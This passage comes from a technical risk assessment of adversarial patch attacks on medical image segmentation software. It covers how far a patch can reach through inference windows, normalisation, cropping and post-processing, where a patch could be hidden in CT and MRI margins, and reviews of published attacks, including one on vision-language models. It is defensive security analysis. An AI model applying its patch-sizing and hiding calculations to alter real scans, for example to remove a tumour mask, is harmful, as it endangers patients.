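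Only the theoretical field can rule out a patch's influence on a label. The effective field is useful for deciding where to test first, but it is not a safety limit. Loos and colleagues measured the response to tiny changes in ordinary images, whereas an attacker searches for large changes that produce an unusual response. A pixel that has almost no influence in a clean scan may have more once a patch has altered the network's internal signals.

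### What attention layers change

"Attention" in a product's documentation can mean two things, which affect reach very differently. The attention gates in Attention U-Net multiply each feature by a weight that the network calculates from features at the same position. Loos and colleagues show that a U-Net with these gates has the same size theoretical receptive field as a plain U-Net of the same depth.

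Self-attention, as in the DANet network that Nakka and Salzmann attacked, combines features from across the input, so a single layer extends the receptive field to the whole input. Transformers are built from such layers. The attention weights also depend on the image, so a patch could in principle increase its own weight, which it cannot do with a fixed filter. Some transformers restrict attention to small blocks, and the assessor then has to count how many layers pass information between blocks. Without that restriction, reach is limited only by how much of the scan the network receives at one time.

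### Inference windows

A full-resolution CT is usually too large for a 3D network to process in one piece on a graphics card. The software therefore moves a fixed block, called the inference window, across the scan and joins the results. In nnU-Net, the window is the same size as the blocks used in training. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, and the software averages their predictions where they overlap, giving more weight to voxels near the centre of a window. An earlier paper, *nnU-Net* (2018), reports up to 64 predictions for a voxel in the middle of a patient, which corresponds to eight overlapping windows, each processed in eight mirrored versions.

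A patch can act through the network only on voxels that share a window with it. Suppose that the window is 128 voxels wide and the voxels are 1.5 mm apart. Two voxels in the same window are at most 127 voxels apart along an axis:

- 127 × 1.5 mm = 190.5 mm

A patch beyond the limit along any axis cannot affect the label through the network. Because the limit applies to each axis separately, the reachable region is a box, and opposite corners of a window can be 330 mm apart.

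For most voxels the reach is shorter. If a new window starts every 64 voxels, the reach in a given direction is between 64 and 127 voxels, or 96 to 190.5 mm, depending on the voxel's position relative to the windows. At the longest distances, the labelled voxel is near the edge of the shared window, where its prediction has the least weight. The software resamples each scan to a standard spacing, which mixes neighbouring voxels, so a margin of a few voxels should be added to the limit.

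The 1.5 mm spacing comes from TotalSegmentator, a free tool built on nnU-Net that Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) trained to label 104 structures on CT. They do not state the window size in *TotalSegmentator*, so the 128 voxels used here are an assumption. An assessor should take the real figure from the configuration file supplied with the model. They also offer a faster version at 3 mm, for which the same window would double the reach.

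The table applies this calculation to several configurations. The nnU-Net rows use the settings that Isensee and colleagues report and list the direction along the body first.

| Configuration | Window (voxels) | Spacing (mm) | Greatest reach (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 128 × 128 × 128 | 1.5 | 190.5 |
| Same window at 3 mm | 128 × 128 × 128 | 3 | 381 |
| nnU-Net, liver CT, full resolution | 128 × 128 × 128 | 1 × 0.77 × 0.77 | 127 × 98 × 98 |
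| nnU-Net, liver CT, low resolution | 128 × 128 × 128 | 2.47 × 1.9 × 1.9 | 314 × 241 × 241 |
| nnU-Net, liver CT, single slices | 512 × 512 | 0.77 | 393 within a slice, 0 between slices |
| nnU-Net, heart MRI | 20 × 256 × 224 | 5 × 1.56 × 1.56 | the whole of a typical scan |

One product can combine several of these networks. For liver CT, nnU-Net got its best results by averaging the predictions of the full-resolution and low-resolution networks, so a patch can affect the final mask as far away as the network with the longer reach allows.

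Other developers use different windows. *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings* (Heras Rivera, 2025) used windows of 56 by 320 by 256 voxels for stroke CT. *AutoPET Challenge 2023* (Hadlich, 2023) used 128-voxel cubes that overlap by three-quarters. The extra overlap raises the minimum reach from 64 to 96 voxels but leaves the maximum at 127.

### Routes around the window limit

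The window limit covers only what happens inside the network. Normalisation, cropping, a low-resolution first stage and post-processing can all carry an effect further.

Normalisation rescales the scan's intensities before the network processes them. MRI intensities have no fixed physical scale, so nnU-Net subtracts each scan's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. Suppose that an MRI has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 200, and that an attacker sets a typical 1% of its voxels to 4000:

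- new mean = 0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 4000 = 337
- new variance = 0.99 × (200² + 300²) + 0.01 × 4000² − 337² = 175,131
- new standard deviation = √175,131 ≈ 418

Before the change, two tissues 100 units apart differed by 100/200 = 0.5 after normalisation. After it, they differ by 100/418, or about 0.24, so the change roughly halves the contrast throughout the scan, even far from the altered voxels. In a brain MRI of 138 by 169 by 138 voxels, a typical size in one of nnU-Net's training collections, 1% of the voxels would fill a cube about 32 voxels wide.

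nnU-Net's training includes random contrast changes, but only by factors between 0.65 and 1.5. The factor here is 0.48, well outside that range, and altering about 0.4% of the voxels would be enough to reach 0.65. Still, this is a blunt attack. It disturbs the whole scan instead of changing a chosen label, and a simple check for extreme values could catch it.

Using percentiles instead of the mean doesn't necessarily stop a patch from affecting distant labels this way. Hadlich found that scaling intensities with limits based on each scan's own percentiles gave a Dice score of 86.7%, against 85.6% with fixed limits, so developers have a reason to choose per-scan limits. But if the upper limit is the 99.95th percentile, an attacker can move it by altering slightly more than 0.05% of the voxels. In the abdominal scan of 39 million voxels described earlier, that is a cube 27 voxels wide.

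A more effective remedy is to normalise each window separately, so that a patch affects only the windows that contain it. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) uses this method for MRI and reports better accuracy than with whole-scan normalisation. But a patch makes up a larger share of a window than of a scan, so a smaller patch can distort the contrast inside the windows that contain it.

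Cropping can also let a patch affect distant labels. nnU-Net trims each scan to the region with non-zero values, which removes a lot of empty space from brain MRI but makes little difference to most other scans. A few non-zero voxels in an empty corner would enlarge the trimmed region and could shift the position of every window, though the shift alone would probably change few labels. The risk is greater in products that first locate an organ and then crop to it, because an error in locating the organ could cut off part of it. *CTARR* (2024), for example, locates body regions on CT by segmenting 19 structures at a coarse 3 mm resolution and aligning the result with an atlas.

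nnU-Net's cascade has a low-resolution first stage for large scans. One network labels a shrunken copy of the scan, and a full-resolution network receives those labels as an extra input. The two reaches add up. For liver CT, the total is 241 + 98 = 339 mm across the body and 314 + 127 = 441 mm along it. A typical slice in that collection is 394 mm wide, so the limit rules out very little.

Post-processing can extend a patch's effect to any distance within the scan. nnU-Net keeps only the largest connected piece of a mask and deletes the rest if this improves accuracy in training, and it does this for the liver. A patch that created a false piece larger than the real organ would make the software delete the real one, wherever it was. This is hard with a liver of 1,500 millilitres but might be feasible with an adrenal gland of a few millilitres. A patch might also break a narrow bridge between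 two parts of an organ's mask, so that the software deletes the smaller part.

### CT clipping and patches hidden in air

CT values are measured in Hounsfield units, a physical scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000, so nnU-Net can treat every CT scan in the same way. It finds the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the values of all labelled voxels in the training scans. It then clips each new scan to those limits, replacing any value outside them with the nearest limit, and rescales the result with a fixed mean and standard deviation. A patch therefore cannot change the contrast elsewhere in the scan. Clipping also removes extreme values like those in *IPatch*.

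An assessor should confirm that a CT product works this way. In *TotalSegmentator MRI*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues (2024) built a model for both MRI and CT. They used nnU-Net's MRI normalisation throughout, even for a comparison model trained only on CT. That design exposes CT scans to the same whole-scan effect as MRI. Wasserthal and colleagues list only two changes to nnU-Net's defaults for the original CT tool, and neither concerns normalisation.

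The effect of clipping on a patch hidden in air depends on what the model labels. If a liver model has a lower limit of −20, for example, every value from −1000 to −20 reaches the network as −20, and a patch made only of such values disappears. To have any effect, the patch would need some values above −20. A common abdominal display setting shows values from −160 to 240 in shades of grey, so a radiologist would see those values as bright marks in what should be black air.

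The protection is weaker in a model that labels the lungs or windpipe, as TotalSegmentator does. Its training values include air, so the lower limit could be close to −1000. Clipping would then leave a patch with values between −900 and −200 unchanged, and the patch would still look black at the abdominal setting. Heras Rivera clipped stroke CTs to a range chosen for clinical reasons, which made the lesions easier to see. A narrower range close to the radiologist's display setting also leaves fewer values for a patch that only the software can detect.

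### How large the patch would be on a CT slice

In *IPatch*, nearly all attacks on single images worked with a patch 100 pixels wide. The paper gives the size of the images it attacked as 384 by 480 pixels in a note on target size. Converting the patch to a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, at 0.8 mm per pixel, gives:

- share of the image: 100² / (384 × 480) = 5.4%
- same share of the slice: √(0.054 × 512²) ≈ 119 pixels
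- width: 119 × 0.8 mm ≈ 95 mm

The smallest patches that fooled the model, at 60 to 75 pixels, would be about 57 to 72 mm wide.

No experiment supports the assumption that patches scale by area. If the number of pixels matters instead, the 100-pixel patch is 80 mm wide. In a 3D network, the patch's share of the window's volume may matter, and 5.4% of a cubic window 128 voxels wide is a cube about 48 voxels wide, or 73 mm at 1.5 mm spacing. The patches in *IPatch* also had unrestricted pixel values, so a patch limited to realistic values might have to be larger. However, it might be easier to make a medical network confuse two organs of similar density than to make a street-scene network label a road as a building.

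### Testing the two proposed hiding places

Mirsky suggested the dark margin of a scan or its first few slices.

The 95 mm patch can fit in the dark margin around the patient. A slice 512 pixels wide at 0.8 mm per pixel covers about 410 mm. If the torso is an ellipse 340 mm wide and 240 mm deep in the centre of the slice, each corner has room for a square with sides of up to about 107 mm. A larger patient would leave less space. Many scanners reconstruct only a circle and fill the corners with a constant value, which would make any pattern there easy for software to detect.

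Distance is not much of an obstacle either. A corner patch beside the liver would be within 98 mm of part of the liver along both axes of the slice, so one full-resolution window could contain both the patch and that part of the liver. A network that processes single slices would receive the patch and all of the liver in that slice. Clipping is the main obstacle for CT, at least in a model limited to soft-tissue values. nnU-Net does not clip MRI in this way, so the dark margin of an MRI is a more plausible place to hide a patch.

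A patch in the first few slices can reach less of the scan. In the full-resolution liver network, slices are 1 mm apart and a new layer of windows starts about every 64 slices. A patch in slices 1 to 5 is therefore only in the first layer and cannot affect any label beyond slice 128 through the network. From about slice 96, the second layer, which does not contain the patch, has more weight in the average than the first. Scans in this collection typically have 432 slices, so more than two-thirds of the scan is out of reach.

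The remaining part may or may not include the liver, depending on where the scan starts. The first 128 mm include much of the liver if the scan starts just above it, but include the bladder instead if the scan starts at the pelvis. The low-resolution network extends the range to 316 mm, which could include part of the liver from either end. A network that processes slices one at a time carries no information between them.

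The patch would also be thin, making up only 3.9% of a window's volume even if the attacker replaced slices 1 to 5 completely. That share is within the range of area shares that worked in *IPatch*, but nobody has shown that a thin slab affects a 3D network the way a square patch affects a 2D one.

### Smaller windows as a way to limit reach

A developer can shorten the reach by making the window smaller. At 1.5 mm spacing, a 64-voxel window lowers the maximum from 190.5 to 94.5 mm. More generally, *IPatch* recommends limiting a model's dependence on global features. The later section on defences covers methods that use such limits to construct proofs about individual labels.

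Narrowing the theoretical field reduces accuracy on ordinary scans, by an amount that varies greatly between tasks. The table gives the Dice scores that Loos and colleagues measured for three field widths, on images resized to 576 by 576 pixels.

| Images | 54 pixels | 204 pixels | 570 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs, X-ray | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Kidneys, MRI | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.880 |
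| Fetal head, ultrasound | 0.775 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| Fetal head, second collection | 0.601 | 0.875 | 0.921 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 0.516 | 0.704 | 0.728 |
| Nerve, ultrasound | 0.469 | 0.775 | 0.795 |

Lungs stand out by contrast alone, so a very narrow receptive field is enough to segment them. Segmenting the other structures requires surrounding context, but most of the gain from widening the field is reached by 204 pixels, about a third of the image's width.

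The liver results of Isensee and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their full-resolution network alone had a mean Dice of 0.804 for liver and tumour, against 0.811 when averaged with the low-resolution network. Leaving out the low-resolution network would therefore lower Dice by 0.007 and reduce the reach from 241 to 98 mm across the body, and from 314 to 127 mm along it. However, they warn that a full-resolution window is too "zoomed in" to separate liver from spleen reliably. A developer would still need to check whether a few patients have serious errors despite the small average loss.

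## Weighing the attack experiments on medical images

Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no published experiment that tests a remote patch on a medical segmentation model. Each published experiment on medical images tests only part of this setup. One attack alters only the background, but it misleads models that generate text instead of segmentation masks. Others change masks, sometimes into a shape the attacker chose, but they alter the whole image, including the target.

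### Background changes that mislead a text-writing model

MedFocusLeak, an attack on vision-language models that *When Background Matters* introduced in April 2026, places its changes most like the attack in this report. The segmentation model MedSAM first outlines the diagnostically important part of the image. The attack then changes only the ten largest squares that fit in the remaining background, by at most 16 out of 255 brightness steps (about 6%).

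The attacker needs no access to the target model. GPT-4 writes a plausible wrong diagnosis, which the attacker puts on a blank image. The attacker then adjusts the words and the pixels in turn, and uses the finished image as a template. Over 300 steps, the attacker alters the background squares of the scan until four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, represent the scan and the template similarly. Another term in the calculation shifts attention weights from the diagnostic region to the altered squares.

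The test used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin photographs. GPT-4 rated how far each model's reply departed from its reply to the clean image, with credit for believable errors. The paper combines this rating with a measure of how similar the two images look, and the result is close to the product of the two. The combined scores were:

- 0.67 for InternVL-8B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which are general models with public parameters
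- 0.57 for BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.34 for MedVLM-R1, which are medical models
- 0.41 each for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models that newer versions have since replaced

These scores compare a model's reply with its own earlier reply, which may itself have been wrong, so they do not measure the share of wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 both wrote the false diagnoses and judged the results. The paper's text also overstates the attack's lead over other attacks on GPT-5, giving the best competing score as 0.225 although the results table lists a competitor at 0.33. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, which is easier to interpret, the attack made BioMedLlama-Vision choose a wrong class in more than 90% of cases.

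The paper also removed or weakened parts of the attack to see what each contributed. The table gives the combined scores.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image part only | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Text part only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No attention term | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Limit of 4 steps out of 255 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limit of 8 steps out of 255 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
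| Complete attack | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The text part of the attack had a larger effect than the image part on all three models, but it is not entirely clear whether the text part changed the question the models received. The threat model lets the attacker alter the user's question as well as the image, whereas the evaluation protocol keeps the question the same for clean and altered images. If the question did stay the same, the false diagnosis only guided the design of the background squares. In either case, an ordinary segmentation network is not open to a similar attack through text, because it takes no question and has no internal representation that matches images with sentences. The image-only scores are therefore more relevant to segmentation, although they too come from an attack on CLIP-like representations.

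An attacker can also produce a wrong sentence more easily than a wrong mask. A vision-language model writes its whole reply from one set of image features, so a shift in those features can change the whole diagnosis. In one example, a report of a possible brain tumour became a report of a normal scan. A segmentation network labels each voxel separately, and its skip connections bring in fine detail from around that voxel. To hide a tumour, a remote patch would have to outweigh the evidence from the tumour, which is still in the scan, at hundreds or thousands of voxels. It would also have to produce particular labels in a particular place, whereas many different wrong sentences count as a success.

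MedFocusLeak also does not measure distance. The experiments vary the number of squares and the strength of the change, and a large background square can lie right beside the diagnostic region. The alteration was also somewhat visible. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 on average, on a scale where 3 meant noticeable but still interpretable changes and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original.

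Other attacks alter only the lesion. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this to fool classifiers of skin and eye images. It cites Ma and colleagues, who found altered medical images easy to detect and attributed this to widespread changes outside the lesion. If that also applies to patches, a radiologist might miss a background alteration that an automatic check would easily find. *LatAtk* also describes DEAttack, which changes medical masks by altering a few pixels in the most sensitive parts of an image. Those parts may include the target, but the same search restricted to pixels outside it would be a remote attack.

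### Masks that fail beside a covered area

An experiment with no attacker provides the best evidence that changing one part of a medical image can spoil the segmentation mask elsewhere. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026) covered part of each image with a surgical instrument and scored the masks only on the tissue that remained visible. When the instrument covered a large area, the Dice scores of MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of the Segment Anything Model, fell by 41% to 60%. The masks either spread into the instrument or missed the visible tissue altogether.

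Nobody had optimised the instrument to cause errors, so a trained patch of the same size could presumably have a larger effect. But the instrument was large, lay against the tissue and hid anatomy that might have helped the model. The result is evidence that a local effect can spread to nearby pixels, but it does not show how far.

Models based on SAM3 kept much more of their accuracy under an ordinary obstruction, but this does not show that they would withstand an attack. Wang and colleagues cut SAM3's precision by about two-thirds with a faint trained pattern.

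### Attacks that choose the shape of a mask

Two older studies achieved what a remote attacker would want, though with changes across the whole image. In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve attacked two U-Nets, one that outlined the optic disc in photographs of the eye and one that outlined skin lesions. For each image, they took a mask from a different image and tried to make the network produce it, so that the false result would have a natural shape.

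At every step, the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack finds the pixels that do not yet have the target label and calculates the next change from those pixels alone. It also takes larger steps as the mask gets closer to the target. Over 1,000 attacks, the average IoU with the chosen mask was 97% for the optic disc and 89% for skin lesions. A simpler version that used every pixel at every step reached only 47% and 43% on the same networks. A tester who had tried only the simpler version would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

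Ozbulak and colleagues had full access to the networks' parameters. They mention that the altered images also worked on other models, but give no figures.

In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) made a network outline the heart in chest X-rays as a playing-card heart symbol while still outlining the lungs and collarbones correctly. They changed the images by at most 2% of the intensity range. On 20 test images, the average IoU with the chosen symbol was 98% for a small symbol and 95% for a large one. The network had evidently not learned a firm rule about what shape a heart can be.

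Bortsova and colleagues also tried to shrink and enlarge each structure's mask, again with a 2% limit, with mixed results. The attack could enlarge the heart mask to 1.8 times its size with an IoU of 95%, but for the lungs the IoU was only 78% on the left and 83% on the right. It often failed to extend the lung masks into the air in the lower corners of the image, the area around the neck or the space between the lungs. Masks were generally hard to extend into regions whose brightness and texture did not suit the organ, especially far from its edge. The network also tended to keep normally touching structures in contact. When the attack shrank a collarbone's mask, the lung's mask often closed around it.

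These limits applied even though the attacker had full access and could alter every pixel, including those to be relabelled. A remote patch cannot alter the pixels to be relabelled, so placing a false organ in empty air would probably be very difficult. To hide a liver tumour, however, the attacker only needs to extend the liver's mask over a small neighbouring area, often of similar density, and nothing in the heart study suggests that this is hard. *IPatch* found the same pattern in street scenes, where patches tended to enlarge nearby regions. The 2% limit makes the comparison inexact, though, because a small patch can still change its own pixels a great deal.

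*Adversarial Heart Attack* includes one small test relevant to whether distant pixels can change a label. When the attack changed only the heart's label and ignored the rest of the mask, the noise spread over the whole image. Restricting the noise to the area within the heart's receptive field made no difference to the masks, but restricting it to a box around the heart disrupted the symbol. Pixels outside the box therefore helped change the labels, and a remote patch would rely on the same effect. The paper does not test noise placed only outside the box.

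This network's receptive field was 184 pixels wide, so a label could depend on parts of the image up to about 92 pixels away along each axis, or about 64 mm at 0.7 mm per pixel.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

The heart-symbol attack failed when it was built on a substitute network. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the substitute and target networks had the same design and shared 77 of their 100 training images. At the 2% limit, the IoU with the small symbol was 37%, barely above the 34% or so that the real heart's outline already had. Bortsova and colleagues concluded that the risk of targeted manipulation is limited when the attacker does not know the target network's parameters.

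That conclusion holds up reasonably well for attacks meant to produce a chosen mask, but it should not be extended to attacks meant to cause any kind of damage. In the same study, noise generated with the substitute network and designed only to spoil the masks reduced the average IoU from 90% to 75% at the 2% limit and to 46% at the 4% limit.

Later work found an attack that transfers much better. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) tested six 3D networks on four collections of scans. Some of their attacks changed voxel values directly, by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their frequency attack treated each block of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and altered the strength of those patterns. Their "attack success rate" is the average fall in Dice, in points out of 100. The table gives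 this rate averaged over the six networks when the attacker had full access.

| Scans | Random noise | Repeated voxel attack | Frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal CT, 30 scans | 0.7 | 41 | 56 |
| Abdominal CT, 1,112 scans | 1.3 | 48 | 59 |
| Heart MRI | 1.3 | 62 | 33 |
| Head and neck tumours, CT/PET | 2.3 | 39 | 27 |

On the smaller abdominal collection, Malik and colleagues then built attacks on a U-Net and tried them on the other five networks. The voxel attack lowered Dice by an average of 1.3 points, barely more than random noise did, while the frequency attack lowered it by 43. Secrecy therefore gives a vendor much less protection against general disruption than the heart-symbol result suggests. However, all six networks had trained on the same scans, which a real attacker may not be able to arrange. The frequency attack also altered the whole input and did not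 try to produce a chosen mask.

Results for whole-image noise may not carry over to patches, as the comparison of network types illustrates. Under full-access attacks with whole-image noise, the two transformer-based networks lost the least accuracy, with average falls of 34 and 36 points, compared with 43 for U-Net and 47 for SegResNet, another convolutional network. According to the abstract, networks of a newer type, Mamba, were the most vulnerable, but SegResNet had the largest average fall. In the street-scene experiments of Shekhar and colleagues, however, the transformer was among the networks worst affected by a small patch. Self-attention may help a network average out faint noise and still let a strong local signal reach every label, but nobody has tested that explanation on medical scans.

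### What strong attacks do to tumour masks

Attack strength matters as much in 3D as it did for the eye and skin images. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) built a benchmark from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of ten CT and MRI tasks with 2,633 scans. They adapted AutoAttack, a set of four attacks for testing claims of robustness. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the Dice score below half the model's average on clean scans.

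Daza and colleagues compared a standard iterative attack with AutoAttack's improved version of it across a range of attack strengths. The area under the curve of Dice score against attack strength was 0.48 for the standard attack and 0.30 for the improved one, where a lower number means more damage. They concluded that earlier medical studies had probably underestimated how vulnerable segmentation models are to attack.

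The benchmark's most relevant result for patients is a single illustrated case in which a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 broke up nnU-Net's liver mask and completely removed its tumour mask. The broken liver mask would alert anyone who looked at it. A careful attacker would try to remove only the tumour mask and keep the liver mask intact, as Bortsova and colleagues kept the lungs intact.

Daza and colleagues also trained their own network, ROG, on attacked scans. This adversarial training made ROG more resistant to attack on most tasks, usually with little loss of accuracy on clean scans, but it helped more with large structures such as the liver. It may therefore give less protection to tumours, which an attacker would have more reason to target. ROG was also less accurate than nnU-Net on the Decathlon's clean test scans, with a mean Dice of 0.69 against 0.75.

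### The thyroid ultrasound study and its defences

The most recent direct attack on medical segmentation masks dates from November 2026. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) trained a U-Net on video clips of thyroid nodules and attacked one frame from each of 31 test clips. The attacker could not see the model's parameters but could submit 500 trial images per clip and receive the mask for each.

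They designed two attacks for ultrasound. The speckle attack strengthens the grainy texture that ultrasound images naturally have, mainly near the edge of the predicted nodule. The frequency attack disturbs mid-sized texture patterns across the image. They then tried three defences that process the image without retraining the model:

- randomised preprocessing, which rescales and blurs the image in five random ways and averages the predictions
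- denoising, which applies one fixed blur and a filter that removes isolated values
- an ensemble, which makes five slightly shifted, noisy or blurred copies and gives more weight to pixels on which the predictions agree

The table shows the mean Dice scores.

| Image | No defence | Randomised preprocessing | Denoising | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
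| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Denoising recovered about 36% of the accuracy lost to the speckle attack and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. None of the defences produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack, but this result is inconclusive because the study, with only 31 images, had less than a 5% chance of detecting improvements as small as those it observed. After the frequency attack, the defences helped the model find more of the nodule, but the model also marked more healthy tissue as nodule, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the Dice score.

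The averages conceal a wide spread. The speckle attack lowered Dice by 0.04 in one clip and by 0.78 in another.

The attacker had an unrealistic advantage because the search measured its progress against the radiologists' reference mask, which a real attacker would not normally have. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that a real attacker could instead try to move the model's mask away from its first prediction. But the attacker was also handicapped by not knowing about the defences. An attacker who knew about them could search for changes that survive blurring, so the recovered scores are optimistic.

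The speckle attack's location matters most when applying its results to a remote patch. The attack concentrated its changes around the nodule's edge, where two labels meet and a small change is often enough to switch one to the other. A patch elsewhere lacks this advantage. Blurring is also likely to work better against fine grain than against a large patch with broad bright and dark areas, so the 36% recovery is little guide to how well denoising would work against a patch.

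A third attack, SimBA, changed one pixel at a time and lowered Dice only from 0.76 to 0.75. With 500 trial images, it could change at most 500 of the image's 65,536 pixels, or 0.8%, so the small drop does not show that general-purpose attacks are harmless. The result does suggest that an attacker who can only submit trial images would need either many more of them or a good idea of which patterns to try.

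### Other recent work on segmentation and CT

Models that segment from a written prompt are vulnerable too. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, to three kinds of medical image. With full access to the model and the smallest limit they tried on changes to the image, an iterative attack lowered Dice from 0.90 to 0.47 on heart ultrasound, from 0.89 to 0.71 on bowel polyps and from 0.92 to 0.89 on skin lesions.

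The skin result is weak evidence of robustness. When Budathoki and Dhakal tripled the limit on changes to the image, the attack did less damage on both polyps and skin lesions. A higher limit permits every change that a lower one does, so a well-tuned attack cannot become weaker. On the skin images, a single-step attack also did more damage than the repeated one at every limit. Budathoki and Dhakal failed to find a universal pattern for medical images, but the attack appears to have been poorly tuned, so such a pattern may still exist.

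The most detailed recent figures on CT come from *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026), which studies software that judges image quality. This software, called a model observer, stands in for human readers when hospital staff look for the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images. It examines scans of a plastic test object, rates how confident a reader would be that a small insert is present, and estimates the insert's position.

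With full access to the model, a single-step attack changed the confidence rating in up to 75% of cases, using image changes too faint to see. It changed the position less often, in about 25% of cases with small image changes and 42% with moderate ones. This fits the idea that one overall score is easier to change than an answer about location. But a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, succeeded about equally often on both, at 52% for the rating and 55% for position.

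Adversarial training reduced the stronger attack's success to 7%, or 13% when the training also covered position, and the software agreed with human readers as well as before. The single-step attack still succeeded in about 60% of cases at a higher strength. Balli and colleagues used tightly cropped images that each contained at most one insert, which are much simpler than an abdominal scan.

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for lung CT and ultrasound. The defence separates the image into coarse structure, horizontal and vertical edges, and fine diagonal detail, then discards the diagonal detail, where Lu and colleagues expect much of the noise to be. They report that accuracy falls less under whole-image attacks and is higher on clean images. The design has two weak points against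 a patch. It preserves coarse structure, which a patch can use, and it adds the filtered features to features from the unfiltered image, so the discarded detail can still reach the network.

### MRI reconstruction, before segmentation begins

An attacker could also interfere before the image exists. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, and software converts them into a picture. Modern software often uses a neural network for this so that the scan can be shorter. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, made tiny changes to the raw measurements so that a short white line would appear in the centre of the network's knee or brain image.

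Their objective has the same two parts as the one Nakka and Salzmann used on street scenes, one for the chosen region and one for everything else. When they converted the altered measurements into images with a basic method that uses no neural network, the images were almost identical to the originals, while those produced by the neural networks differed much more.

Buğday and colleagues describe the attack as highly successful, partly because the objective reached a very small value. But that value depends on the scale of the data, and other figures suggest that the control was imperfect. For brain images reconstructed by a U-Net, the average structural similarity between the clean and attacked images was only 0.68, where 1 means identical. A short line covers too little of the image to explain such a large difference, so other areas must also have changed. With a different network, VarNet,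 the average was 0.98. They also found that standard image-quality measures could not reliably identify images with false details.

This attack would affect segmentation differently from a remote patch. Every raw MRI measurement contributes to the whole image, so distance has no clear meaning at that stage. The radiologist would also see the false detail and would have no clean image for comparison. A segmentation network might then correctly label the false detail as it appears in the image, so testing the segmentation software alone would not reveal the problem.

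### The evidence side by side

The table orders the studies by how much they reveal about a remote patch on a medical segmentation model.

| Study | Where pixels changed | What output changed | Attacker's access | Result | Implication for a remote patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When Background Matters* | Ten background squares | Written diagnosis | None to the target; public substitutes | Combined scores of 0.34 to 0.67 on six models | Background changes can mislead medical AI; no evidence about masks or distance |
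| *Seeing Through the Tool* | Area under a surgical instrument | Mask of the visible tissue | No attacker | Dice fell by 41% to 60% in two models | A local change can spoil labels beside it; reach unknown |
| Bortsova and colleagues | Whole X-ray | Heart mask, in a chosen shape | Full; also a substitute | IoU of 95% to 98% with full access; failure with the substitute | Pixels outside the organ help, but masks resist extension into unsuitable regions |
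| Ozbulak and colleagues | Whole image | Optic disc or skin lesion mask, in a chosen shape | Full | IoU of 97% and 89% | A believable false mask is possible when the target itself is open to change |
| Daza and colleagues | Whole CT or MRI scan | Organ and tumour masks | Mostly full | nnU-Net lost a liver tumour in an illustrated case | Tumour masks are fragile; weak attacks give false reassurance |
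| Malik and colleagues | Whole 3D input | Organ and tumour masks | Full; also substitutes | Frequency attack from a U-Net cost other networks 43 Dice points | General damage can transfer; transfer of a chosen change remains unproven |
| Dietrich and McShannon | Mostly the nodule's edge, or the whole image | Nodule mask | 500 trial images and the reference mask | Dice fell from 0.76 to 0.47 or 0.65 | Attackers can manage without parameters, but the stronger attack worked at the target |
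| Budathoki and Dhakal | Whole image | Mask from a written prompt | Full | Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.47 on heart ultrasound | Prompted models are also fragile; no test of distance |
| Balli and colleagues | Whole cropped CT image | Confidence rating and position | Full | Success in 52% and 55% of cases; 7% to 13% after adversarial training | Training helps against faint noise; no test with patches |
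| Buğday and colleagues | Raw MRI measurements | The picture itself | Full | False line in the picture; less control with one network | A separate route to a wrong mask, outside a test of the segmentation model |

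## Establishing who could alter a scan, and closing the routes

In nearly all the medical experiments, the attacker already had the image. In a hospital, an attacker would first have to gain access to the image file, interfere with the scan before the file exists, or corrupt the segmentation model during training. Each route requires different access, which determines who could use it and which control would stop them.

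### Motives and documented cases

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, concentrate on money. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Their examples suppose that insurers or regulators have begun to rely on software to read images:

- A dermatologist alters skin photographs so that the software approves unnecessary surgery.
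- A company running a drug trial alters chest scans so that the treatment seems to work.
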